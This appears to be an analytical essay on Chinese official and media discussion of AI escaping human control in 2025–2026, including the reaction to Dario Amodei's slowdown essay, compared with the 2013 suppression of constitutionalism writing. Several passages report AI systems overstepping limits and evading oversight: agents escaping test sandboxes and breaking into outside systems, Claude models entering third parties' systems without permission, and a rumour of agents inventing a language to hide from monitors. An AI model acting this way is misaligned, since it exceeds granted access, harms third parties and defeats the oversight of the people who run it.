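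More recently the regulator has objected to content for its tone. AFP's *China says imposed punishment on Xiaohongshu over content* (2025) reports that on 11 September 2025 the CAC ordered warnings and "strict punishment" for managers at Xiaohongshu over "trivial" and "negative" posts. The complaint was mainly about celebrity gossip, so it isn't evidence of concern about posts on AI. In 2025 the regulator also campaigned against content that stirs up pessimism or anxiety, and an essay on human extinction could easily fit that description.

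Four days after the Xiaohongshu announcement, the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework appeared under the same regulator's guidance. Its passage on runaway AI sounds at least as alarming as anything a moderator would want to remove, so bloggers have a good argument that the topic is open for discussion. But the Framework doesn't define how alarming a post must be before a platform should remove it, and platform managers who have just seen their counterparts at another company punished have reason to be careful.

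The difference is partly one of genre. TC260 puts its warning in a catalogue, next to a list of precautions. A blogger competing for readers is more likely to lead with the frightening part and skip the precautions. If a moderator removes that post for spreading anxiety, the reason may be its tone, and the same warning in duller prose might stay up. A phrase such as "bottom-line thinking" could help a little, because it presents the worst case as something to prepare for. The benefit would come from that argument, so a blogger could also get it by writing about precautions in plain words.

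### What a deletion archive can record

Several groups outside the platforms' control save what censors remove. GreatFire runs FreeWeChat, which tracks deleted posts from WeChat's public accounts, and FreeWeibo, which does the same for Weibo. Citizen Lab used both as sources of test material. China Digital Times collects censored terms as well as deleted texts. Its editors used a Citizen Lab tool to compile a list of censored search terms before the 2024 annual meetings of China's legislature and advisory body.

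An archive of deleted posts can show that censors remove writing on a subject, but finding no essay on runaway AI there would prove much less. Censors may tolerate the subject, bloggers may avoid it, or censors may delete such essays and nobody saves them.

There are good reasons to take that last possibility seriously. An archive that copies public posts can't copy the ones a site holds back, and in the 2013 experiment about a quarter of all posts were held back and never published. A WeChat message that the filter stops leaves no public trace either. When censors target posts that have been published, they remove most of them within a day, so an archive has to copy posts quickly. If volunteers choose what to save, they will probably choose famous names and political scandals over a long technical essay about shutdown commands.

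Archives also leave out the posts that stayed online, so the 2011 method would still be the obvious way to measure how often essays survive. A researcher would download every new post that mentions both AI and *shikong*, note whether it quotes an official phrase and whether it names Xi, and then check which posts are still online a day and a week later. Someone would have to read every post, because *shikong* is also used for ordinary malfunctions, such as a delivery robot going out of control.

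## September 2026, when American calls to slow AI were attacked in Chinese media

By September 2026, Chinese authors had good official backing for writing about AI that escapes human control. Xi had named the danger in July, and regulators had described it in some detail. Then an American executive gave much the same warning while demanding that China be held back, so anyone in China who kept writing about the danger could seem to be taking his side.

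The executive was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came out on Saturday 12 September.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei wrote that AI development had sped up sharply over the summer and that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety research could catch up, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*狠踩大陸AI發展？*). A second commentary on the Korean site OhmyNews, *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, explains that his plan had three stages and Anthropic would carry out the first alone, giving outside evaluators the same standing access as its employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

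Amodei accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he warned democratic countries not to be naive. If they held back and China broke the agreement, China's AI might become powerful enough to let it dominate other countries. He argued that democratic countries should therefore slow down only as far as their lead allowed, and protect that lead in the meantime. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes Amodei's request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against chip smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres, and unauthorised "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of somebody else's. If governments and companies did all this well, he expected it to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

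The essay is therefore an imperfect test of what happens when a foreigner repeats a leader's warning, because a Chinese editor could agree with what it said about runaway AI and still be angry about the chips. The quarrel had also begun earlier. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the charge had no basis in fact or law. It threatened countermeasures but said it was still willing to talk.

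### The first replies

The *Global Times* responded on 13 September with a short unsigned commentary, which the *Beijing Daily* reposted as *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Aiming at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"). The commentary says the essay appears to be a rational appeal but contains many hidden clauses for containing China. It claims the real aim is to protect American dominance in advanced technology and keep China out of global AI governance.

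The commentary concedes that the rapid development of AI has "indeed" (的确) brought safety risks, ethical hazards and a 技术失控危机 (crisis of technology out of control), and says that all of humanity faces this problem. The same four characters, 技术失控, appear in its opening summary of what Amodei says he wants to avoid. Xi had also used them, about technology in general, in his January speech on future industries, six months before he spoke of AI and loss of control in Shanghai.

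The commentary also translated Amodei's "pace" as 控制节奏, "control the rhythm". The Chinese wording makes him seem to be asking for control, and the commentary attacked him for wanting to control China's development rather than AI.

The Global Times mainly argued that China is too large and too open a supplier of AI for anyone to leave out. If Americans cut it out of the industry, the newspaper said, they would only increase the cost of trial and error and the 失控隐患, the hidden danger of loss of control. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report, carried this sentence to foreign readers. The Global Times is right that China can't be left out, because a slowdown that binds only some of the leading developers leaves the others free to continue. Amodei had said himself that he would need China. But the newspaper doesn't explain why excluding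 China would lead to more trial and error or a greater danger of losing control. Companies on the two sides might stop sharing accident reports and so repeat each other's mistakes.

*China Daily*, which is aimed at foreigners, followed with an editorial on 14 September, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The editorial calls the essay and the support from Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies in Washington and keep investors enthusiastic. It compares the three companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

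This unfairly blurs two positions. As OhmyNews points out, Altman and Musk had publicly supported a slower pace, not the measures against China. The editorial is friendlier towards the end, where *China Daily* says the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and looks forward to their planned dialogue on AI safety. Like the *Global Times*, it accepted that AI has consequences that need managing.

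### "Fearmongering" or "threat narratives"

On the same Monday, a Reuters reporter asked the foreign ministry about the American calls and about the claim that a Chinese lead in AI could endanger American security. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity. In the English version that most foreign media used, he added that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and serve nobody.

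Guo's phrase, 散播各种威胁叙事, means spreading threat narratives of various kinds, and Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* translated it that way. The phrase is narrower than "fearmongering", which sounds like a judgment of people who warn about AI. CCTV's *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程* (2026) presents the remark as a reply to American companies that call Chinese AI a threat to the United States. On that account, Guo was objecting to claims about China, and his criticism would not apply to an essay on machines that resist shutdown.

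Xinhua's less careful headline, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026) ("Spreading AI threat narratives is in no party's interest"), adds "artificial intelligence" before "threat narratives", and the article's account of the question starts with the call to slow down. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean stories in which AI itself is the threat. A nervous platform moderator would have some reason to choose this broader meaning, but there is no evidence that any did.

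The ministry's position became a little clearer the next day, when Guo said that no single country or company could find an effective solution and called for true multilateralism. Despite the dispute, the ministry also repeated the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" that day.

### Official warnings in the same two weeks

Chinese officials had also been giving warnings. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance towards frontier models that get around sandboxes (closed test environments), evade safety limits and attack real production systems, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This is close to loss of control in the strict sense, because the model has crossed a boundary its developer set.

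In CNA's account, Wang blames the behaviour of the models and names no country, though listeners could probably think of one. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. But in August, researchers said, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had bypassed a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Wang's first complaint fits both cases, while the last, about attacks on real systems, fits the American case better.

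Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned of a different danger in a government outlet on 13 September. He wrote that the most capable American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the computer systems on which China's essential services depend, and he called for stronger AI security in every area. A model fully under an American operator's control could still endanger a Chinese power grid. As one would expect from the head of an intelligence service, his warning therefore fits the meaning of "controllable" that concerns attackers.

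Chen's article appeared the day after Amodei's essay, but ministers' articles usually take longer than a day to prepare, so he may not have been replying to it. But each man says that the other country's most advanced AI endangers his own country. Guo condemned threat narratives on Monday, a day after his government published one about American models.

Version 3.0 of the Framework also came out that Monday, with its warning that AI might improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, notes that Amodei had cited the same process, recursive self-improvement, as a reason for caution.

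| Date | Speaker | Danger | Where the blame falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Wang Lihong | Models that leave test environments and attack real systems | The models' behaviour, with no country named |
| 13 September | *Global Times* | Technology out of control | A problem for all humanity, which Americans would worsen by excluding China |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin | Harm to China's critical infrastructure | Advanced American models |
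| 14 September | *China Daily* | Risks that neither country can manage alone | American executives who leave China out |
| 14 September | Foreign ministry | Disruption of global AI governance | People who spread threat narratives |
| 14 September | TC260, Framework 3.0 | Self-improvement beyond human foresight and control | The technology in general |

The texts share most of their vocabulary of risk, control and humanity, but they differ in whom they blame, largely depending on the type of text. The regulator and its standards committee have to tell developers what to do, so they describe how models behave. The newspapers and the ministry were answering Americans and wrote about American conduct instead.

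Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". The comparison between Amodei and TC260 supports his view well. In CNA's interpretation, the American debate is about whether AI could end humanity, while Chinese policymakers mostly treat AI as a powerful technology they can govern with standards, regulation and state oversight. Unlike Amodei, they have not proposed evaluators who work inside companies. They rely on developers' duties, security assessments and outside tests.

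However, Tse was speaking about experts, who did not write the editorials. Much of the September dispute was about who would make the rules and who would get the chips, and two governments could fight over both even if they framed the risk identically and gave it the same priority.

### A blogger who called the danger imminent

The frankest Chinese attack on Amodei is a blog post by Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times* and still a prolific commentator. He published it on 14 September on Phoenix's platform for users' own articles. The title of Hu (2026), *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, accuses Amodei of wanting to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI.

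Hu writes that Amodei is trying both to counter competition from China and to remove the risk of AI loss of control, which Hu calls imminent (迫在眉睫). Hu believes that Amodei sincerely wants to remove this risk, a more generous view than *China Daily*'s. Hu is also more careful than the newspaper about Altman, who he says has never publicly attacked China's open-source models.

His evidence for the danger is informal. He says computing power in American laboratories is growing faster than the means to control it, and the risks of AI agents may be growing faster than their usefulness. He has read that a group of agents founded a religion and tried to invent a language people couldn't understand, to avoid human monitoring. He admits that not all such stories are officially confirmed. He also knows several people who use the agent OpenClaw or plan to, and says nearly all of them keep it on a separate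 computer so it can't steal their bank passwords.

Hu then says that such risks are really occurring in the laboratories of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this forced Amodei to propose a slowdown. He compares American AI to an enormous head on a stunted body, and says that Chinese AI has developed inside a working society and is healthy. He dismisses as pure nonsense an argument he had seen in Western media that open-source models are more likely to get out of control because anyone can alter them.

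This is the weakest part of the post. Hu gives no reason for the dismissal. CNA reports that experts worry about open models because people can modify and redistribute them with little oversight, and Kimi K3 had bypassed its sandbox the month before. Hu's own example also counts against him, because his acquaintances with the spare computers are presumably in China, and their precautions would make little sense if the risk existed only in California.

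Hu does not quote Xi on human control or use the formula. He had little need to, because his post attacks an American and defends Chinese industry. The post is also weak evidence of what an unknown blogger could publish, because a former editor of a Party newspaper takes less risk in calling the danger imminent than a student who does so without mentioning the United States.

Hu opens with what may be his most useful evidence, that he has seen some people in Chinese technology circles follow Amodei's reasoning and treat the proposal as a way of protecting humanity. He says he respects these friends, but he doesn't name or quote them. He treats them as mistaken and asks them to consider what Washington might do with a slowdown, but doesn't suggest that anyone should silence them.

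### What the experts in the Global Times said

Over the next few days the *Global Times* asked academics and industry analysts for comment, and most of them discussed American motives. In the newspaper's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang calls it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Countries often strengthen their position before they negotiate, so the two aims aren't strictly contradictory. But Amodei would be asking China to accept the weaker position first and trust him afterwards, and it is hard to see why China would agree.

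Liu Shaoshan, who works on robots at an institute in Shenzhen and used to work with Amodei, offered an economic explanation. If a company persuades people that its technology will decide the future of civilisation, governments treat it as strategic infrastructure, competitors find it harder to enter the market, and its valuation rises. Companies therefore gain in the short term from making AI seem more dangerous than it is. Liu nevertheless warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously. The two claims are compatible, but few others in the dispute acknowledged both.

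The newspaper also repeated doubts raised by American critics, including an investor who accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in his own company.

Xin Qiang of Fudan University worried that American politicians were neglecting the danger that Liu suspected American companies of exaggerating. He told Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that the politicians were so occupied with containing China that they might push safety and long-term risks aside. President Trump had just dismissed the people who warned about AI as "very negative forces" and said that whoever wins AI wins.

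Chen Qingrui's article cites recent events as evidence that AI systems were starting to exceed the limits set by their developers. Anthropic had reported four incidents in which Claude models got into third parties' systems without permission, and OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of cyberattack ability. All the examples are American, and the article omits Kimi K3, although the report on its escape from the sandbox was only weeks old.

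By 16 September the tone was harsher. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, experts argue that the executives who want to slow down and the politicians who refuse to are both trying to contain China. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade calls the slowdown, with its talk of runaway AI, a "packaged narrative" that protects investors' interests. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicts that no company will really slow down, since each wants only the others to do so. As support, Qi cites a Stanford estimate that the best Chinese models are within 2.7 per cent of the best American ones. A narrow gap gives American companies a motive to complain about competition, but it isn't evidence about whether their models can escape.

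Li came closer than anyone else in these articles to calling the danger a pretext. Three days earlier, the same newspaper had called the danger a real problem for all humanity. Both can be true, because a company can use a real danger as an excuse. But a reader who saw only the later article would hardly learn that the danger was real.

None of these experts is quoted citing Xi on human control. The closest thing to a quotation from an official is Guo's remark on fearmongering, which both Chen Qingrui and Qi repeat. That remark, about the Americans, was the most useful official statement for these journalists during the dispute.

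### Whether anyone supported slowing down

No Chinese author named so far supported Amodei's slowdown or proposed a Chinese one. Hu's unnamed friends are the only sign of agreement.

On 15 September, the nationalist news site Guancha published *"AI降速论"，没有回答一个根本性问题* (2026) ("The 'slow AI' argument has not answered a fundamental question"), apparently a translation of a foreign author. The article says that people who want to accelerate AI and people who want to slow it down both overlook the value of human beings and treat technology as an end in itself. Wen Ping had made a similar complaint in *Qiushi* in July. This argument lets an author be pessimistic about AI without joining the American calls to slow it down, but it does not help set a limit on what companies may build.

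The press campaign does not fully explain the lack of support, because slowing down was already unpopular in print before Amodei suggested it. The government had been pushing companies to bring AI into every industry since early 2026, and Li Zheng, who described a loss-of-control disaster in June, had already rejected crude braking.

Anyone who wanted to argue for slowing AI could have cited a good Chinese precedent. In 2023, companies held back their chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules on generative AI, and released the chatbots after the rules took effect that August. This delayed releases but not development, so it falls short of what Amodei wanted. But Chinese regulators caused the delay, and did so for domestic reasons. Neither Hu nor the *Global Times* commentary of 13 September mentions it.

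The official tone softened after Trump and Xi's September summit, where they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI that would include a channel for incidents. At the ministry's briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter raised the issue of keeping AI under human control, saying that China had always wanted a broad approach that covered this and ethical rules. The reporter asked whether China was now adopting the narrower American approach. According to the China Review News Agency's *中方：願同美方開展人工智能等領域對話溝通* (2026), Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States.

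Outside observers largely agreed on what China had objected to. According to OhmyNews, the dispute was over why American companies should set the limit on how fast AI develops, not over having a limit. A month after the essay, Lim (2026) wrote in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, a column in Singapore's *Straits Times*, that Beijing wants an equal say with those who set AI standards. This reading is plausible for the diplomats but generous to Ma and Li, who ridiculed the idea of slowing down itself.

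### Did the formula keep the subject open?

Xi's speech may have kept AI loss of control an acceptable topic during the September attacks, because officials and newspapers could not call runaway AI an American invention without contradicting what he had said eight weeks earlier. The *Global Times* acknowledged the danger even as it attacked the American calls, *China Daily* called for the two countries to manage it together, and TC260 released its most alarming Framework yet on the same day as the ministry's rebuke. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report that overlaps with CNA's, quotes Xi on human control to show that the concern had reached the top of the Chinese state.

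But the newspaper and Hu both conceded the danger of *shikong* without quoting him. The *Global Times* had also printed strong articles on the subject before his speech, so it might have made the same concession anyway. At most, his endorsement influenced them indirectly, by making it awkward to deny the danger outright.

The other reading is that the press could discuss a danger only if it was foreign or manageable. This fits most of what the newspapers printed, and it fits Hu almost perfectly. It doesn't fit TC260's text, which treats deception and resistance to shutdown as defects of AI models in general. It also doesn't easily explain Liu's warning about long-term risks or Hu's polite tone towards people who agreed with Amodei. This reading implies that editors and censors refused other material, but there is no record of that here. Reporters who ask trade experts about an American rival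 will get answers about trade and rivalry even without instructions from editors or censors.

The first reading fits the regulators better and the second fits the newspapers. Nearly all the commentary appeared in the four days after the essay, when writers were responding to an insult and slower publications, such as academic journals, had not had time to respond.

Neither reading has been tested on the hard case, in which a Chinese author writes that a Chinese model might escape its operators and that Chinese companies should therefore slow down. Such an author could have used Kimi K3 as the example and cited Xi's demand for human control.

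## When quoting Xi failed to protect writers on the constitution in 2013

Nobody is known to have used Xi's words on AI to argue against national policy in that way, but in January 2013 two publications did so with his words on the constitution. Xi had led the Party for less than two months, and both relied on speeches he had just given. Propaganda officials forced changes to the New Year editorial of *Southern Weekly*, a newspaper in Guangdong province, and the authorities closed the website of the Beijing journal *Yanhuang Chunqiu*.

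### What Xi said about the constitution

On 4 December 2012, the constitution's thirtieth anniversary, Xi declared: 依法治国，首先是依宪治国；依法执政，关键是依宪执政. Roughly, governing the country by law means above all governing it according to the constitution (依宪治国), and the key to holding power by law is holding it according to the constitution (依宪执政). He also says, in the official English text, *Commemorate the 30th Anniversary of the Promulgation and Implementation of the Current Constitution* (Xi, 2021), that nobody may act beyond the constitution, that the Party itself must stay within it, and that "the life of the Constitution is in its implementation". He admits that the mechanisms for enforcing it are incomplete.

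Xi sets limits on this in the same speech. The first of his four points is to keep the correct political direction, and the last is to uphold the Party's leadership. He wants the Party to turn its views into the will of the state through legal procedures. Qian Gang writes in China Media Project's *Xi's missing terms emerge again* (2014) that a constitutional scholar told him the leadership reads 依宪治国 as a reference to the constitution's preamble, which makes the Party the country's leading force. Much of the public read it as a promise of reform.

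Xi had also begun to speak of the "Chinese Dream", by which he meant the rejuvenation of the nation. He used the slogan so generally that others could easily read their own hopes into it.

### Two New Year messages

*Southern Weekly* printed a greeting to its readers every New Year. Dai Zhiyong, a senior editor, called his draft for 2013 "China's Dream, the Dream of Constitutionalism" (中国梦，宪政梦). The draft circulated online, and ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, published a translation. Near the start, Dai quotes Xi's sentence on implementation but attributes it only to "those who govern". He then recounts 170 years of defeat, revolution and cruelty, and argues that wealth and a strong state are not enough without dignity and freedom. He says people can criticise authority openly only if power is limited and divided, and concludes that the Chinese dream should be a dream of constitutionalism.

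Xi had said that decision-making, executive and oversight powers should function independently but in coordination, with the Party leading all of them. Dai's argument went beyond Xi's by leaving out the Party's leadership.

*Yanhuang Chunqiu*, which published essays by reformist retired officials, was more specific. In its message, translated by the China Media Project, the magazine calls the constitution a ready-made consensus for political reform. It goes through the constitution article by article, including those on the legislature's power to remove national leaders, free speech and independent courts, and concludes that the document is "essentially void". It wants a constitutional court, a special committee of the legislature or some other body to enforce the constitution, and a "movement to preserve the Constitution" (维宪行动) to overcome the people who profit from ignoring it. Near the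 end, it quotes Xi by name, from a recent tour of Guangdong, on the courage to break down "the fences of entrenched interests".

The editors worded the text carefully by official standards. They never used the word 宪政 (constitutionalism) in the Chinese text, and their central demand, that the Party should be "under the law", was their interpretation of a sentence in the Party's own charter.

On 3 January the journal learned that the authorities had cancelled its website's registration. Visitors to the site found a cartoon policeman holding up a badge. Yu's *Yanhuang Chunqiu website closed down after editorial on constitution* gives the stated ground as "not registering". TimesLIVE's *China shuts website of leading reformist magazine* (2013) reported that the journal said it had received no reason, and that the offending message was still on its microblog the next day. In Radio Free Asia's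 *Media Confronts Party Over Reform*, the veteran journalist Gao Yu said the authorities were reacting to the message but also wanted to look tough on the internet. The timing makes the message the most likely cause, though no official confirmed it.

### The rewriting and the protest

Since May 2012 *Southern Weekly* had needed the provincial propaganda office's approval for the theme of each issue, according to China Media Project's *Why Southern Weekly said no* (2013). But ChinaFile reports that the first changes came from the newspaper's own chief editor, Huang Can, who disliked the draft's liberal tone and ordered a revision that halved it to about 1,000 words. The propaganda office then asked for major changes. Senior editors approved a new version in the early hours of 1 January and went home with their phones off. Overnight, officials summoned Huang and a deputy and ordered more changes,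 which the other editors discovered in print. Posts online blamed Tuo Zhen, the provincial propaganda chief, though China Media Project's *A New Year's greeting gets the axe in China* (2013), written the day the issue came out, could not confirm his role.

The censors kept Xi's sentence about implementing the constitution in the printed greeting, but cut the argument Dai had attached to it, including the word "constitutionalism" and everything about dividing power. They also named Xi, which Dai had not done, and added a quotation from him on national rejuvenation. The new title, "We Are Closer to Our Dream Than Ever Before", echoes a *People's Daily* editorial of 1 January.

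The political scientist Fewsmith writes that the staff petitioned the provincial authorities and then went on strike, and that the authorities removed the editor. He also quotes a *Global Times* article, reprinted by newspapers across China, which said that anyone with common sense knew there was no room in China for a "free press". Supporters outside the newspaper wrote open letters. Heidelberg University's *Debates on the Nanfang Zhoumo Incident of January 2013*, an archive of these texts, includes one that urged Guangdong's Party secretary to sack Tuo, and another by self-described Confucianists that grew from 18 signatures to 58. The popular blogger Li Chengpeng posted an essay on the affair, *You Can Expunge the World, but Not Dignity* (2013), and censors deleted it three times.

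### Document No. 9 and the press campaign

On 22 April 2013 the General Office of the Central Committee sent Party organisations a notice about seven "false ideological trends". The notice, now known as Document No. 9, was leaked to a Chinese-language magazine in the United States. ChinaFile, which published an English translation as *Document 9* (2013), was confident that the text was authentic.

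"Western constitutional democracy" comes first among the seven. The General Office complains that people used the constitution's anniversary to raise the banners of "defending the constitution" and "rule of law", and that some used "constitutional dream" to distort the Chinese dream. It names no publication, but the second complaint fits Dai's title.

This is the best evidence so far that quoting a leader can make things worse. An essay in favour of dividing power would have been unwelcome even without a slogan from Xi, but because Dai linked the two, the authorities could add a charge of distortion. The notice also condemns the separation of powers, so we cannot tell how much the extra charge mattered.

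The press campaign began the next month. In the Party journal *Red Flag*, Yang Xiaoqing attacked *Southern Weekly*'s idea of a constitutional dream and argued that constitutionalism was a product of capitalism, even when it was called "socialist." Qian Gang, who followed the campaign for the China Media Project, found Yang's article on 44 websites. He found a later article, which said American constitutionalism existed in name only, on 153.

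Qian nevertheless doubted that the leadership had planned the campaign carefully. From May to August, the main edition of the *People's Daily* published no articles against constitutionalism, and the most aggressive authors used pen names. Scholars who defended constitutionalism used their own names and still got their work online. Cai Xia of the Central Party School published a 30,000-word defence in June. The law professor He Weifang reminded readers that Xi himself wanted the constitution implemented and power shut in a "cage of regulation". Quoting Xi remained a common tactic even though it had failed in January. In printed newspapers, however, Qian found only six headlines in four months that used the word "constitutionalism" favourably, and 11 that used it critically.

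### A difference of two characters

The approved and the condemned wording are almost the same in Chinese. Removing the first and third characters from Xi's phrase 依宪执政 leaves 宪政 (constitutionalism).

| Wording | Meaning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 依法治国 | governing the country by law | Officials promoted it throughout |
| 依宪治国, 依宪执政 | governing and holding power in accordance with the constitution | Xi's phrases of 2012, which official media largely dropped in 2013 and restored in October 2014 |
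| 宪政 | constitutionalism | The media could use it until spring 2013, when the campaign against it began |

Part of the difference is grammatical. Xi's phrases describe how somebody governs, and everyone knows that this is the Party. 宪政 names a system of government, which the General Office took to include separation of powers, multiple parties, general elections, independent judiciaries and armies that belong to the state. The distinction is still a fine one, because Xi also called in his anniversary speech for the "independent and impartial exercise" of judicial power, though he did not mean independence from the Party.

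In September 2014, a *Global Times* editorial asked well-intentioned advocates of 宪政 ("constitutionalism"), who wanted stronger rule of law, to say 依法治国 ("governing the country according to law") or another common term instead (Global Times 2014). It argued that 宪政 had taken on a special political content, while Chinese had plenty of words that were not "polluted". The newspaper was conceding that some people who used 宪政 might want the same thing as people who used acceptable terms.

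Dai could hardly have known this when he wrote his draft. Until then, Qian had classed 宪政 as a term that the Party neither promoted nor prohibited. By the end of 2014, Qian (2014) judged in *Reading Chinese politics in 2014* that nearly all the previously tolerated vocabulary of political reform had become taboo.

Xi's own wording was not safe either. Qian's counts for the China Media Project show that 依宪治国 or its companion phrase appeared in six *People's Daily* articles in December 2012, in none in January 2013, once each in February and March, and then not again until August. A writer who quoted Xi word for word in the summer of 2013 was therefore repeating something that the Party's main newspaper had almost stopped printing. In 2014 the Central Propaganda Department published a primer of Xi's speeches that left out the anniversary speech, and about 10 million copies were soon in circulation.

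Xi used the phrases again on 5 September 2014, but they were nearly left out of the Central Committee's decision on the rule of law that October. Hu Yunteng, a judge who helped draft the decision, later told a Guangzhou newspaper that the drafters had included the phrases, then removed them after some departments called them unnecessary. The drafters restored them on 23 October, the last day of the committee's meeting, because some leaders asked for them (China Media Project, 2014). An article under a pen name of the State Council's information office immediately warned readers not to confuse 依宪执政 with Western 宪政. Qian found the article on 106 websites (China Media Project, *China's constitution roller coaster*, 2014).

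The Party has continued to promote Xi's anniversary speech while opposing Western "constitutional government". When it published a volume of his writings on law in 2025, Zhengzhou Daily (2025) listed the speech first among the main pieces. ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* reports that a February 2023 notice still told legal theorists and educators to resist "constitutional government".

Censors could delete an ordinary user's post even when it quoted the constitution itself. On 4 December 2014, China's first Constitution Day, the *People's Daily* posted the whole constitution on Weibo and invited everyone to read it. Censors deleted a user's post that contained only Article 35, on freedom of speech and assembly, and a neutral remark about the occasion. ChinaFile's *On First Annual Constitution Day, China’s Most Censored Word Was ‘Constitution’* also describes a critical post that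 quoted Xinhua on the difficulty of implementing the constitution and was still online when the article appeared.

### What made the stretch dangerous

Dai and the editors of *Yanhuang Chunqiu* used Xi's words to demand binding limits on the Party. Xi had said that the Party must obey the constitution, but he left the Party to enforce this itself. The editors wanted a court or a committee to decide whether the Party had obeyed. Villagers who practised rightful resistance could cite a central rule against a county official and hope that higher officials would help. Writers who use Xi's words to limit the whole Party have no higher official to appeal to, because nobody ranks above the Party's leaders.

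A demand of this kind could sometimes be published, at least in January 2013. MCLC's *constitutionalism*, a press report on an academic mailing list, describes a signed editorial of 21 January in the Central Party School's *Study Times*. Its writer proposed a committee under the national legislature to stop laws that violate the constitution, which is close to one of the journal's suggestions. But the writer called on the Party to set up the committee, did not call the constitution void or announce a movement, and was writing in a newspaper of the school that Xi had headed until shortly before.

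The other dangerous feature was public protest. It helps to explain why what followed was so severe, but not why officials rewrote the greeting, because the staff protested only afterwards. The activist Guo Feixiong, who had joined the protests over *Southern Weekly*, went on trial in November 2014 for "gathering crowds to disturb public order", a charge about the crowd rather than the constitution. The 2013 censorship experiments also found that collective action mattered more to censors than criticism did. In Document No. 9, the General Office complains about open letters and petitions as well as ideas.

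But people could be punished without protesting. In October 2014 a Beijing court indicted the filmmaker Shen Yongping for "illegal business operations" after he made a documentary about a century of Chinese constitutionalism.

### Arguments about AI that would carry the same risk

Applying this to AI is an inference, because no Chinese text on AI is known to have been treated the same way. The closest parallel would be an argument that the state's own use of AI needs controlling. A writer could quote Xi's demand that AI remain "always under human control" and then ask which humans control the police's facial recognition cameras or the filters that delete posts. If the writer answered that citizens should control them, through courts with the power to switch them off, the writer would be turning a duty that officials usually place on developers into a limit on the Party.

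Every quotation in that essay could be accurate. The author could even add Xi's remark about putting power in a cage and conclude that AI will be controllable only when power is. That would use the official word "controllable" to call for limits on power, as Dai's title used "Chinese Dream" to call for constitutionalism.

It would probably be acceptable for an author to make a milder request, such as asking police forces to log what their AI systems do and require officers to get a superior's approval for risky uses. This also concerns the state's use of AI, but the Party would be supervising its own officials, as Xi wanted it to do with the constitution.

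The 2013 constitutional arguments were dangerous because they called for limits on the Party, and most existing Chinese arguments about loss of control do not. Writers who want off switches, tests before release or licences for powerful models are asking the Party to restrict companies, which gives it more to do. Hong Yanqing's warning about human survival sounds alarming, but it doesn't call for limits on the Party either. A call for China to slow down falls between these arguments and the constitutional ones. It contradicts government policy, but the Party would still decide whether to slow down and could reverse the decision.

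The way people make a demand could matter as much as its content. A professor who recommends off switches in a journal takes little risk. If 1,000 engineers signed an open letter making the same recommendation, or went on strike for it, officials would have to deal with an organised group.

The 2013 case differs too much from the AI case to serve as a forecast. A constitution settles who may govern and within what limits, so almost any strong reading of it affects the Party, while most readings of "controllable" do not. In January 2013 Xi was also new as leader, and nobody outside the leadership knew how far he meant his words to be taken. By 2026 TC260 had described loss of control in three successive Frameworks, so writers on AI had a much better idea of what officials would accept. But they were also writing after the hardening that Qian observed in 2014, which may have left them less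 room to discuss anything that touches the Party's power.

*Southern Weekly* also had a large general readership and a reputation for testing limits, while much of the boldest Chinese writing on AI is for specialists. But an audience can grow quickly. The last lines of Dai's draft include the Russian proverb that one word of truth outweighs the world, which Alexander Solzhenitsyn used in his Nobel lecture. The actress Yao Chen, who had more than 38 million followers on Weibo, posted the proverb there with the newspaper's logo.
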